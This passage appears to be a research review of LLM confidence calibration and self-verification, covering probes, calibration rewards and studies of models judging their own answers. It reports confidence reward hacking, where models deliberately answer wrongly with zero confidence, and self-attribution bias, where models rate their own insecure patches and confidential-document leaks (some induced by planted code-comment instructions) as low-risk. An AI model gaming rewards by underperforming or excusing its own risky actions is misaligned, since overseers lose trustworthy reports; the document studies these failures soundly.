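Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a generated set of arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, for a total of five datasets.

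Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which let them measure a model's accuracy without sampling answers. They defined its accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a small set of added parameters and a linear probe to predict this number. The probe takes a weighted sum of the network's internal activations and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The copy of the model with the added parameters can no longer answer questions, so the original model still has to supply the answers.

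Each dataset was split by topic, so that no test topic appeared in training. For MMLU-Pro, the models trained on law, physics and nine other subjects and were tested on computer science, history and philosophy. For MedMCQA, the test topics were ophthalmology, physiology and skin. For arithmetic, the test topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training topics included addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers and multiplication by longer numbers.

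Before training, the models' written percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, the average correlation was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model on every dataset. Training does not account for the whole rise, because the first figure comes from written percentages and the second from the probe. There is no like-for-like baseline, since an untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers. The average also includes the two arithmetic sets, whose test questions closely resemble the training questions.

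### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

To find out what the probe had learned, Yax and colleagues compared its output with a second quantity, output consistency. If the model gives option $j$ the probability $p_j$, and there are $M$ options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly, which gives a consistency of 0. A model that puts all its probability on one option has a consistency of 1. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so consistency and accuracy can come apart completely, as in this example with four options:

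| | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Firmly wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A probe that tracks consistency gives the first two rows the same confidence. The results on the held-out medical topics roughly matched this pattern. For Qwen3.5-9B, one of the newer models in the study, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence formed a U when plotted against accuracy. It was high where the model was nearly always right, lower at intermediate accuracy, and high again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero because the model consistently chose the same wrong option.

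The probe also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although accuracy on many questions was lower. A probe that relies on consistency would be expected to stay at or above 25%, because the least consistent answers are guesses among four options, which are right 25% of the time, and more consistent answers are right more often on average.

The pattern reversed on four-option arithmetic. The same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so on this task the probe identified the questions that the model consistently got wrong.

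Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets to check whether arithmetic mistakes are simply easier to detect. The confidence of models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on the other subjects. Whether confidence tracked accuracy therefore depended on whether the model had trained on similar questions. The researchers also used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure the distance from each of the 38,581 test questions to the 100 most similar training questions. As the distance grew, confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

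Early in training, the models' confidence began to track the consistency of their answers, and this carried over to new topics. It began to track accuracy later. After several passes through the MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA training questions, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but on held-out topics it still followed consistency. The models seem to have learned how well they do on particular questions and very similar ones, much as an outsider could from their graded answers.

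One objection is that the probe may just be copying the answer probabilities, which are easy to read at the end of the network, where it sits. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. Its average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and it mostly stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, but it still tracked consistency.

Consistency is a useful signal for filtering outputs when a model is competent, because most of the answers it gives consistently are then right. Even on medical topics absent from training, consistency had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy. But this filter lets through the errors a model makes consistently, and sharpening would make the model repeat them even more consistently.

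The study has clear limits. Yax and colleagues describe the models as having 3 to 9 billion parameters, although one, Phi-4, has 14 billion, and all ran in a compressed 4-bit form. The models made their forecasts before answering, and they answered in one step, without written reasoning. A model that reasons first could notice a contradiction that a one-step forecast misses, but it could also become more confident in the wrong option.

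### Rewarding calibration on maths and testing it elsewhere

Other studies report that trained confidence carries over to new tasks fairly well. Many of them build on reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, and states a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

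$$y - (c - y)^2.$$

The first term of RLCR's reward is for a correct answer. The second, the Brier score, penalizes the model by the square of the gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue that a reasoning model should state its confidence both before and after it works on a problem, because it has different information at each point. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one, so training moves its first estimate towards the share of its sampled attempts that were correct. Afterwards, it has a particular answer to assess, so training moves its second estimate towards 1 if that answer is correct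 and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is the sum of a correctness term and a calibration term for each estimate.

All the training problems were math problems with numerical answers. The tests also covered graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model. The accuracy column is for CALIBER, and accuracy under the other two rewards was similar.

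| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE, correctness reward only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, correctness reward only | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (as in training) | 0.780 | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.502 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| GPQA | 0.382 | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.503 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.674 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
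| SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.627 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

When trained with only a correctness reward, the model was close to 100% confident in every answer on GPQA, and its confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding either calibration reward, RLCR or CALIBER, helped a great deal. CALIBER had the lowest calibration error in every row, but its advantage over RLCR was almost entirely in calibration. On the three new question sets, confidence scores from the two methods ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well.

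Calibration and discrimination also respond differently to a change of task. On TriviaQA, CALIBER ranked answers as well as it did on maths, but its calibration error nearly tripled. On GPQA, its calibration error rose by a similar amount, but it also ranked answers poorly, scoring a wrong answer above a right one about 41% of the time. Its confidence would therefore be far more useful for filtering answers on TriviaQA than on GPQA, a difference that calibration error alone doesn't show.

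The model's confidence seems to reflect, to some extent, whether questions are beyond its ability. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so CALIBER's average confidence must have been at least 75% on maths, at most 48% on GPQA and at most 35% on SimpleQA. It fell a long way as the questions got harder, but was still far too high on SimpleQA, where the model was right only 5% of the time.

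To check that matching the targets to the two estimates matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. At 7 billion parameters this made little difference on maths, where the ECE was 0.024 after swapping and 0.028 before. On SimpleQA it was 0.529 after swapping and 0.296 before, and the original version had the lower ECE on every new question set, for this model and for one with 30 billion parameters. Tests on familiar questions alone would have missed this. (The maths figures are also slightly flattering, because the researchers chose which saved version of each model to report by its results on the same maths questions.)

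Confidence changed only modestly between the first estimate, given before reasoning, and the second, given after. On the new question sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by 5 percentage points on average when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first kind of estimate. Its method, CoCA, also trains on maths. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it reduced the ECE from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. Finlay and colleagues got much worse results from a simplified version, with an ECE of 0.661 on SimpleQA for their smaller model. CoCA applies the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence and the correctness reward only to the answer. The simplified version doesn't separate the rewards this way, and the models and training problems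 also differed, so this isn't a failed replication. Li and colleagues also trained separate predictors of correctness, some on the model's internal states and one on the question text. They found that these predictors' gains on maths did not reliably carry over to code and factual questions, which fits the finding about distance.

### Fixed corrections and corrections made on the spot

A much simpler correction can also transfer. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, work with phrases such as "probably" and "I believe". Three small models, standing in for human readers, estimate how confident a response sounds. A formula with two fitted numbers, $w$ and $b$, then corrects the average estimate $\mu$:

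$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w\,\log\tfrac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Another model rewrites the response with hedging words that match $\mu'$. The researchers fitted the two numbers on part of each of three question sets and applied them to the other two. They also tried the formula on two other signals, token probabilities and agreement between samples. Averaged over five models, calibration error in the rewritten text fell in every pairing, by 12% to 62%.

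For the correction to work on a new task, the model's confidence there only has to be wrong in the same direction, which is the condition Yeh and colleagues give. A formula that turns 90% into 70% helps wherever the model is overconfident by a similar amount, but it worsens calibration on a task where the model's 90% answers are right 90% of the time. When $w$ is positive, the formula keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve their AUROC, and the same wrong answers stay at the top of the list.

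*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a method that keeps training a model while it answers new questions, rather than carrying over a correction from old ones. The model answers a stream of 2,000 questions from four public datasets. When the uncertainty in its output changes enough to suggest a new kind of question, SECL trains it on the next 50. This training moves the model's stated confidence in small steps towards a version of P(True) that compares its answer with alternative answers. The original model, as it was before this training, supplies the target without an answer key.

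| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, P(True) target | ECE, after SECL | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, P(True) target | AUROC, after SECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.154 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.521 |

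Hedna and colleagues stress that the trained models have a lower calibration error (ECE) than the P(True) target they learned from. But all four models also have a lower AUROC than the target, and three have a lower AUROC than before training. After SECL, Phi's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, so using a confidence threshold to choose answers for human review would select them nearly at random. Anyone who can run the extra computation would do better to filter answers with the P(True) target directly.

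The benefit also depends on the order in which the datasets arrive. Reversing the order shrank the reduction in ECE for Llama 3.1-8B from 63% to 16%. The method needs no labels while it runs, but the researchers chose its settings using experiments scored against known answers.

The most useful test replaced the P(True) training target with agreement among ten samples. Llama 3.2-3B ended with an ECE of 0.432, far worse than its 0.170 without training. Training reproduced the overconfidence of the agreement signal as faithfully as it had reproduced the better P(True) signal. Agreement may still rank answers usefully, but its raw value is a poor estimate of the probability that an answer is correct.

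These groups mean different things by a shift. Finlay and colleagues change both the subject and the form of the answer, and the model never sees the new kind of question before the test. In Yeh and colleagues' work, only the correction comes from elsewhere. SECL trains on unlabelled questions from the new dataset, so the dataset becomes partly familiar as the model works through it. None of the three groups checked whether the transferred confidence tracks accuracy or consistency, and a signal that tracks consistency could produce most of their gains. The good transfer results therefore don't rule out a persistent failure on mistakes the model makes consistently.

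### How a calibration reward can pay for wrong answers

Training a model to state its confidence more accurately can also backfire, because the model can become well calibrated by giving wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the reward is only the Brier penalty, $-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with probability $p$ of being right does best by stating $c = p$, which gives an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, or −0.21 when $p$ is 70%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, its reward is 0, the highest possible.

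Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets they tried. Near the end of training, a model that hacked the reward could answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Adding a payment for correctness helps, but the size of the payment matters. If the Brier penalty has weight $k$, an honest model that tries its best expects

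$$p - k\,p(1-p) = p\,\bigl(1 - k(1-p)\bigr).$$

A deliberate mistake with zero confidence still gets a reward of 0, so honest effort has a higher expected reward only if $p > 1 - 1/k$. With $k = 1$, the RLCR reward, this is true for any nonzero chance of success. With $k = 2$, the model does better by sabotaging every question on which its chance of success is below 50%. A common alternative replaces the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, $\ln c$ for right answers and $\ln(1-c)$ for wrong ones, for which the threshold is about 65%.

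The results on one dataset fit well with the prediction that the damage falls mostly on hard questions. The dataset consists of questions about a set of source texts. Tan and colleagues removed two of the texts at random so that some questions became much harder. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
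| Brier penalty only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and log penalty | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

With the double penalty, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. Measuring only calibration could fail to reveal this loss, because a model that answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. This incentive doesn't always have an effect, because training can reward that response only if the model happens to produce it. The same penalty left accuracy almost unchanged on one maths dataset and reduced it to almost zero on another.

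Refusals can arise in a similar way when developers train a model for accuracy first and confidence afterwards. Li and colleagues warn that the model can then raise its score in the second stage by changing its answers, through refusal or evasion, so CoCA trains accuracy and confidence together with separate rewards. Finlay and colleagues keep a term for correctness in their reward for the same reason.

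### Rewards that remove the incentive

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. Let a right answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. Honesty has to be the best policy, so this must be highest at $c = p$, which requires

$$p f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0.$$

The reward must also encourage effort, so an honest model's expected reward, $p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, must never fall as $p$ rises. Its derivative is $f(p) - g(p)$, because the terms with $f'$ and $g'$ cancel by the first condition. At every level of confidence, then, the reward for a correct answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one.

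Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to check this at a confidence near zero. With a Brier penalty of weight $k$, a right answer at zero confidence earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe if $k$ is at most 1. The logarithmic penalty fails because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. If the logarithmic penalty is scaled down far enough, sabotage is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is about 1% or less, and this version caused no visible hacking in the experiments.

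*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) proposes a quiz that leads to the same family of rewards. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. Averaging over values of $t$ gives a reward that depends on stated confidence and can't be gamed in this way. Weighting the average by $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the RLCR reward.

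In the experiments, models trained with safe rewards were mostly about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone. But one safe reward, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic forms, greatly reduced accuracy on a difficult maths dataset, where the share of right answers on the easiest problems fell from 53% to 33%. Removing the incentive to fail therefore doesn't guarantee that training goes well. The models were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters.

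All these rewards need an external check of whether each answer was right. They also don't solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks, because even a model with every incentive to report its chance of success honestly may have only its own consistency to judge by when the subject is new.

### Larger models, and estimates of overall ability

The largest model trained in any of these 2026 studies had 30 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared four open models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without training any of them. The shift they studied was towards more specialised knowledge, from TruthfulQA to the general academic questions of MMLU and then to medical exam questions. They scored answers using P(True) and eight other methods.

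GPT-4.1 was much more accurate than Ministral-3-3B, the smallest model, but it wasn't consistently better at judging its own answers. With P(True), GPT-4.1's AUROC was higher on TruthfulQA (0.71 vs. 0.57) but lower on MMLU (0.62 vs. 0.67) and the medical questions (0.64 vs. 0.65). Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the quality of the signal stays roughly stable across model sizes and subjects.

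That conclusion rests on the best of the nine methods for each model and question set, chosen after the answers were marked. No single method was best in every case, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which to pick. The paper calls its measure "Calibration-AUC", but it is an AUROC, so it measures only discrimination. Ministral answered only about 20% of the medical questions correctly, so even a fairly good ranking leaves many wrong answers among the accepted answers.

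A model can also be asked to estimate what share of a set of tasks it can do. This estimate can err in the opposite direction from the model's confidence in individual answers. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 60 of 100 problems, then solves 75 and states 95% confidence in every answer. It has underestimated its overall ability by 15 percentage points but is overconfident in its individual answers by 20. A frontier model that underestimates its overall ability may therefore still be overconfident in a wrong answer.

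An accurate estimate of a model's overall accuracy doesn't show which of its answers are right. The 30-billion-parameter model that Finlay and colleagues trained with the simplified version of CoCA had an ECE of only 0.023 on maths, so its average confidence was within 2.3 points of its accuracy of 82.8%. But its AUROC was 0.508, close to the chance level of 0.5. The model had learned how often it solves such problems but could hardly tell which ones it had got wrong. An overall estimate may still be useful for deciding whether to give a model a certain kind of work. A small sample of marked answers can correct that estimate, but rescaling the confidence scores can't fix a random ranking of the answers.

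## Experiments in which models check their own and each other's answers

A model may approve a faulty patch that it wrote itself for at least three reasons. It may approve nearly every patch, whoever wrote it. It may judge this patch less strictly because it appears to be its own work. Or it may lack the knowledge needed to detect the fault, in which case it would approve the same patch from anyone but still reject patches with faults it can detect.

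Each reason calls for a different fix. General leniency may only need a stricter threshold. Leniency towards work that appears to be the model's own should disappear when a program copies the patch into a new conversation. Missing knowledge requires a judge that has it or an external check. All three raise the false-accept rate, so researchers can't identify the cause from that rate alone. They therefore vary who appears to have made the same error, or have different judges assess it with the presentation unchanged.

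### One action in two places in the conversation

A chat model's input is a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used these labels to present the same action as someone else's work or the model's own. In their baseline, the action appears in the user's turn of a new conversation, and the model rates how correct or how risky it is. In the previous-turn condition, the action is in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model produces the action and rates it within one response. Self-attribution bias is any shift from the baseline towards a more favourable rating.

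They tested 10 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One task used SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. In the baseline, the ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When a model rated its own patches, the AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. At 0.89, a failing patch outscores a working one in about 11 comparisons out of 100, against 1 in 100 in the baseline. The ratings rose mainly for failing patches, so a stricter threshold can't fully undo the damage. (These AUROC figures appear to come from a single pairing, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about which of the two gave the ratings.)

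A second task tested security. The researchers planted code comments, disguised as instructions from the maintainers, to do something unsafe, such as write an insecure database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these instructions. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own.

In a simulation in which a model could email confidential documents to outsiders, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating code did not consistently reduce the bias.

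Stating who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. When Khullar and colleagues kept the baseline format but added a sentence attributing an insecure patch to the model itself or to another model, average ratings typically moved by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. The position of the patch in the conversation mattered far more. Hiding the author's name therefore leaves the stronger cue in place if the developer still asks for the review as a follow-up question. Confessions, in which a model reports on its own conduct after acting, use the same follow-up format.

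### Why tests on fixed examples look better

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. Khullar and colleagues reproduced this kind of test by placing another model's patches in the assistant's turn, as if the judge had written them. In the pairing above, the AUROC was then 0.99 in both self-attributed formats, the same as in the baseline. It dropped only when the judge had actually written the patches.

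This could easily mislead a developer. A follow-up question takes less compute than a new conversation because it reuses computation from earlier turns, and on fixed examples it seems to be just as accurate. The developer would then set a threshold for a judge with an AUROC of 0.99 but deploy one with an AUROC of about 0.9.

The result also shows that the follow-up wording does not raise scores by itself, since the same wording had almost no effect on scores for other models' patches. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. However, the bias can also appear when the judge did not produce what it is rating. In 200 scenarios with phishing emails, scam pop-ups and similar hazards, many judges gave lower risk ratings when an action appeared in their own turn, even though none of them had produced it. All of these conversations were short, so the size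 of the effect in long agent sessions is uncertain.

### Errors that models can correct but leave standing

An error can survive because a model rates it favourably, or because the model continues after it without comment. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same wrong answer or wrong reasoning into either the user's message or the model's own response, then let the model continue. If the model reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message but not when it is in its own response, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

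The tests covered 14 open models that had not been trained to reason at length. The errors ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to mistakes that models had actually made in solving harder maths problems. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's own response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
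| In the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| In the model's own response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A value of 0% means the position of the error makes no difference, and 100% means the model never recovers from an error in its own response. The average was 64.5%. The value for Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models Tsui also tested, was 41.4%.

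The models were not asked to judge whether the answers were correct, so the blind spot is not a false-accept rate. An error in the user's message also invites a reply, unlike an error in the model's own finished sentence. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of starting a new turn. Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, which supports the idea that a missing prompt to look again is a large part of the problem.

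Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary instruction-training datasets, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

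That last result seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that more reasoning did not help, but the two studies involved different kinds of errors. Tsui planted errors before the model had a chance to reason about them. The faults in a reasoning model's finished patch are those the model already missed while reasoning, so more of the same reasoning is less likely to find them.

The most informative of Tsui's tests used errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have known enough to fix more, since they can fail to correct an error in the user's message for other reasons, but the share is still far below what the 64.5% figure might suggest. The planted errors were mostly easy to correct, while a model's natural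 errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak. Presenting these small models' own errors as the user's would therefore get only a small share of them corrected.

Earlier research on self-correction found similarly discouraging results when a model had no answer key, tool or person to help it. According to Tsui, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) showed that models give worse feedback without known answers to guide them, and Kamoi and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to poor error detection. The models in both papers are now old, but the distinction between detecting an error and being able to fix it still matters.

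### Six judges and the same wrong answers

Testing whether a model is unusually bad at catching its own errors requires several judges to assess the same errors under the same conditions, so an experiment that changes only the presentation can't show it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with six open models that answer questions about medical images, such as scans and tissue slides. The models had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the questions came from five public datasets.

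The models were very lenient in general, accepting on average 71% of their own wrong answers when they judged them in a fresh conversation. They did not accept right answers much more often. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the reported averages imply that they accepted about 81% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. A stricter threshold can't make such a judge a useful filter.

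Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were also worse at judging their own errors. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge every answer, each in a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written it. Since every answer was wrong, each acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a mistake.

A simple comparison of acceptance rates would still be misleading. One judge may accept almost everything, and one model may make unusually convincing errors. Jin and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates several influences at once and treats some of them, such as the difficulty of each question, as random variation. In simplified form,

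$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1 - P(\text{accept})} = a_v + b_g + c_d + s_v\,[v = g] + \text{random terms}.$$

Here $v$ is the judge, $g$ is the model that produced the answer, and $d$ is the dataset. The term $a_v$ measures how lenient the judge is in general, and $b_g$ measures how convincing the producer's errors are to judges in general. The bracket equals 1 when the judge and producer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $s_v$ measures how much more lenient the judge is toward its own errors than $a_v$ and $b_g$ would predict. The random terms account for variation across questions, individual inputs, and how each judge handles each question.

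The odds ratio $e^{s_v}$ is the factor by which the odds of acceptance increase when the error is the judge's own. All six ratios were above 1 and statistically significant. If a judge would otherwise accept an error with 70% probability, a ratio of 2.32 raises that probability to 84%, and a ratio of 8.53 raises it to 95%.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
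|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |

The last two columns come from a separate sample of 1,200 answers, half of them right. Every judge also favoured its own right answers over other models' right answers. On average, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0). But no single judge showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and on the odds scale four of the six had a slightly stronger preference for their own answers when those were right. The evidence that these models favour their own answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so more when the answers are wrong.

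### An own-error effect with the author hidden

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from their different comparisons. Khullar and colleagues treat a fresh conversation as the remedy for self-attribution bias, while Jin and colleagues found strong favouritism in fresh conversations. Khullar and colleagues present the same action to the same judge in two ways and compare the results, so any leniency present in both cancels out. A judge that approved all its own errors in every format would show no self-attribution bias by this measure. Jin and colleagues keep the presentation fixed and compare the judge's treatment of its own errors with its treatment of other models' errors, so such leniency would show up in their results.

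The measures differ as well, because even an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't reveal how many failing patches pass a given threshold.

In Khullar and colleagues' pairing, however, failing patches received about the same baseline ratings whether or not the judge had written them. Those judges were frontier models in 2025 and could see the code, whereas the medical judges were small models that could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a judge has so little independent evidence, its verdict may depend mostly on whether the answer matches the one it would have given.

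Jin and colleagues' data make it likely that models accept their own wrong answers because they make the same mistake again when judging. They asked each model to answer again without showing it the first answer. On questions that the model had originally got wrong, 79% of the new answers repeated the old error or were compatible with it. A model that misreads a scan as showing the left lung will probably misread it again, accept "left lung", and reject another model's equally wrong "right lung". It can do this without recognising which answer is its own. The same tendency would also make judges favour their own right answers, as they did.

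Jin and colleagues list answer style as another possible contributor and do not claim to have identified the mechanism. One could separate the effect of style from that of shared belief by looking only at questions on which two models gave the same wrong answer in different words. If a judge accepted both versions equally often, the shared belief would explain the effect. If it accepted its own version more often, style or some form of recognition would have to contribute.

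### What a second look has to add

Asking the judge to solve the problem first should not help much if it repeats the original mistake. According to the mathematical results, the false-accept rate of commit-first judging could be as high as $1 - s$, where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the producer got wrong. In a sample of Jin and colleagues' data, models that answered again got only 8.3% of those questions right, so the false-accept rate could be as high as about 92%.

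The measured rate came close to it. The table compares four ways of judging, averaged over the six models and five datasets. The first column follows from the false-accept rates and balanced accuracies that Jin and colleagues report. (The 73% for plain verification is slightly above their headline average of 71%.)

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verification | 84% | 73% |
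| Answer again without seeing the candidate, then compare | 95% | 90% |
| Describe the image first, then judge the candidate | 74% | 59% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% |

Jin and colleagues' own method, MirageCheck, rechecks answers that plain verification has accepted. The model first produces a rival answer without being shown the candidate answer. It then turns the difference between the two into one neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model is given the image and this question, but neither answer, and writes down what it observes. The model then decides which answer the observation supports, without being told which one was the candidate. If the observation doesn't support the candidate, the program withdraws the acceptance.

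Acceptance by MirageCheck multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.6, compared with 1.15 for plain verification. This is a real improvement, but MirageCheck also rejects many right answers and still accepts two in five wrong ones. On MedXpert-QA, a difficult set of expert questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than plain verification.

A smaller test shows that missing knowledge isn't the whole problem either, because the models often failed to use a decisive fact even when the prompt included it. Five of the models judged claims about whether a marked region lay in, for example, the left or right half of an image. Without help, 55% of their clear verdicts were right, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose only to 60% when the prompt gave the region's exact horizontal position, which settles the question, and was 53% when the prompt gave its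 vertical position, which is true but irrelevant.

The consequences build up when a model revises its answer in response to its own verdicts. Jin and colleagues had models do this for five rounds, without training them. At the end, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval, and at most 6% had become right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck as the judge, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy.

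### Errors that different models share

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when checking its answers, a different model can check them instead. How much this helps depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option among the questions both got wrong.

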